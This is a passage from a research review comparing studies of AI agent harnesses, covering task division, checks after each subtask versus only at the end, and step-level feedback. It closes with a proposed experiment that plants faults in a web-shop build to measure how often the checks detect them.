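Dividing the job added 3.3 points, and so did checking it once at the end, but the division took more than ten extra minutes and the final check took two. Together they added 5.0 points, less than the 6.6 expected from adding their separate gains, so they probably prevent some of the same failures. Zheng and colleagues don't report how much the scores vary between repeated runs, and differences of two or three points on 104 tasks could be partly chance. In 17 tasks, the version with only a final check beat the full harness.

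The final check caught few of the imperfect results. In the full harness, 95 of the 104 results passed it at the first attempt, but only 58 tasks ended with a perfect score. At least 37 imperfect results therefore passed, and the check flagged at most nine. If any imperfect score counts as a fault, the check's detection rate was at most 9 in 46, or about 20%. That standard is strict, since a result can lose points for small flaws, but a better verifier might still have improved results more than either feature did.

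Dividing the work seemed to matter far more in an experiment on operating Android phones. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (Favreau, Lo and colleagues, 2026) studied a harness in which five agents plan the task, track the subgoals, describe the screen, decide what to do and carry it out. The harness ran 90 tasks from the AndroidWorld benchmark twice each and succeeded in 79.4% of runs. When a single agent did everything, the success rate fell by 26.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 16.7 to 35.6).

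The paper calls this removing "decomposition", but the change also merges five roles into one, in addition to removing the separate planning and tracking of subgoals. The single agent had to hold the plan, the screen and the whole history in one context. The experiment therefore compares a team of specialised agents with a generalist, and the use of increments is only one of the differences between them.

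It isn't clear why the team did so much better. Favreau and colleagues designed the separate roles to stop agents losing track of their progress or acting on outdated information. They also tested an even simpler single agent, with all the harness's safeguards off, which failed 105 of 180 runs. Those two problems caused only 12 of the failures, and preventing all 12 would have raised the agent's success rate by about 7 percentage points. Repeating the same useless action caused 20 failures, and misreading the screen caused 31.

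Removing the final check of the goal lowered the score by 3.3 points, but the interval for that change includes zero, ranging from a loss of 10.6 points to a gain of 3.3. On a second benchmark of short tasks with simple web pages, the single agent scored 78.2% at $0.38 per task, while the team scored 70.2% at $0.63. The difference in scores could be due to chance, but these results don't support dividing a short task.

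### A check after every subtask

Of these harnesses, the one in *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) works most like the checked increments in this report's web shop. A managing agent chooses one subtask and writes its acceptance criteria. A second agent carries out the subtask in a fresh context. A third, the auditor, inspects the resulting files, programs or screens but isn't permitted to change them. The manager then chooses the next subtask from a record that contains only facts the auditor has confirmed.

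The researchers compared this harness with Claude Code working alone, using Qwen 3.7-Plus for both. On WeaveBench, whose 114 tasks combine desktop programs with a command line, the harness raised the share of tasks passed from 51.8% to 80.7% but used 2.3 times as many tokens. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which uses only the command line, it raised the share from 69.7% to 77.2% with 24% fewer tokens, so extra computation can't explain that gain, at least on average.

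The record helped in one WeaveBench task, in which the agent had to gather evidence about a video connection. During the task, a dialog box in a network analysis program stopped responding. Claude Code running on its own noticed this but kept returning to the box for more than 400 steps. In the other harness, the record listed the evidence still missing, and later agents collected it by other means.

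The auditor doesn't help when the acceptance criteria are wrong. On Terminal-Bench, success rose from 59% to 89% in system administration, where a checker can test whether a program is installed and running, but fell from 79% to 67% in data science. Ma and colleagues explain that success on some of the data science tasks depended on thresholds or conventions that weren't available to the agents, so the manager could misinterpret the requirement and the auditor would then approve a wrong answer. Both groups were small, with 27 and 24 runs respectively.

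This trial compared whole harnesses. The new harness added subtasks, fresh contexts, a written record and an independent auditor, and the researchers didn't test removing any of these individually. A version with the same subtasks but a single audit at the end would have shown what the frequent checks contributed. The researchers also didn't control whether the subtasks were slices or layers, because the manager chose each one as it went along.

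### Feedback on every step

Before these harnesses existed, Uesato and colleagues compared judging each step with judging only the outcome. In *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (2022), they trained models on school mathematics. Models given feedback only on their final answers got about as many answers right as models given feedback on each line of reasoning. But making the reasoning itself reliable required feedback on the steps, or a scoring model that imitated such feedback.

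Lightman and colleagues, in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), found that feedback on individual steps also helped a model select correct answers. They trained one scoring model on labels for individual steps and another on whether final answers were right, then had each choose the best of many attempted solutions to competition math problems. The model trained on step labels chose a solution with the correct answer for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for the model trained on final answers.

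Both studies concern how to train a model or a checker, and neither divided the work differently. A line of algebra is also much easier to judge on its own than an agent's decision to create a database column. Later results with agents have been more modest. In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, judging the work every five steps instead of once at the end helped only slightly.

### What each trial varied

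Sorting the results by what the researchers changed shows how little evidence isolates any one factor.

| What changed | Trials that changed it along with other things | Trials that came closest to changing it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Division of the job | Ha and colleagues; Anthropic's 2026 harness; Favreau and colleagues; Ma and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues: 3.3 points better with subtasks, but 38% slower |
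| Frequency of checks | Ha and colleagues; Anthropic's 2026 harness; Ma and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues: 3.3 points better with one check than with none. *Let's Think in Two Steps*: 0.8 to 1.6 points better with a check every five steps than with one at the end |
| Quality of the checker | Anthropic's 2026 harness; Ma and colleagues | *Let's Think in Two Steps*: 1.5 to 8.0 points better with a two-stage judge |
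| Amount of computation | Nearly all of them | None |
| Slices or layers | None | None |

The large gains all come from the trials in the middle column, where it is unclear which change produced them. The trials in the right-hand column make the cause easier to identify but found smaller gains, and even in those trials the versions that did better usually used more computation.

Several experiments on related questions don't provide the missing evidence. MAKER used single-step increments throughout its million-move run, the VAT pilot varied the number of workers but validated every decision in all arrangements, and FeatureArc gave every agent its work in stages.

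All these trials also measured whether the finished work was right. None measured what share of the faults the checks found, how soon they found them or how precisely they located them, though people claim that increments improve all three.

### The missing experiment

A trial of those claims could use the web shop with its ten new features. The same model would build it under four plans: slices checked after each tenth of the work, slices checked only at the end, and layers on each of those two schedules. Comparing the schedules would show what frequent checks add, and comparing slices with layers on the same schedule would show whether the way of dividing the work matters.

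Every plan needs the same total budget of tokens for building, checking and repairing. A run checked only at the end would then have more tokens left for repairs or a second attempt. Without equal budgets, the trial would again compare unequal spending, as the $9 against $200 comparison did. All four plans would also end with the same hidden tests, including tests that combine features.

The slices and the layers can't have the same intermediate checks, because half-finished layers have no screen to test. Before the work begins, one person should write end-to-end tests for the slices and contract tests for the layers, using the same requirements and spending equal time on each set. The trial would then compare the two plans, each with the best checks it allows.

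To calculate a detection rate, the researchers must know how many faults there were. The harness can ensure this by planting them. As soon as the agent writes the relevant code, the harness changes it in a way fixed in advance. The faults should differ in how they come to light:

- The whole-euro discount column, which a test of that column or of the discount feature can expose.
- The one-address customer account, which causes no trouble until the agent builds delivery options.
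- The refund rule that misreads the stored discount, which fails only when a customer returns part of a discounted order.

Some runs should have no planted faults, to show how often the checks raise false alarms. The researchers should also label the agent's own first mistake in a sample of runs, since planted faults may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
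|---|---|
| Detection rate | Planted faults that a check or an agent reports before delivery, divided by all planted faults |
| Detection delay | Tokens the agent uses between the planting of a fault and the first report of it |
| Localisation | Share of reports that name the right part of the code, and the number of steps between the place named and the true origin |
| Final quality | Share of hidden tests passed, and whether the whole shop works |

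An agent may overwrite a planted fault without noticing it. Counting this as a detection and not as a lucky repair could distort the results. So could leaving faults that nobody found out of the average detection delay, because a plan that catches only the easy faults would then seem the quickest. Researchers can avoid this second problem by reporting the share of faults found after each amount of work.

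To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 75% in the share of faults found, the trial would need about 150 planted faults under each plan, or 30 runs with five faults each. Faults in the same run are likely to be found or missed together, and allowing for a modest correlation of 0.1 raises the number to 42 runs per plan, or 168 in all. If each run cost $200, like Anthropic's six-hour run, the total would be about $34,000, plus the cost of runs without planted faults. The runs should cover several jobs besides the shop, because a single program might happen to suit one plan.

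This design tests automated checkers. To test people, the researchers could give one group of reviewers the finished shop's code all at once and another group the same code in ten parts, with equal reading time and the same planted faults. With five faults per reviewer and the same assumptions, each group would need about 42 people, whereas the 2018 trial of divided code changes had 28 in total.
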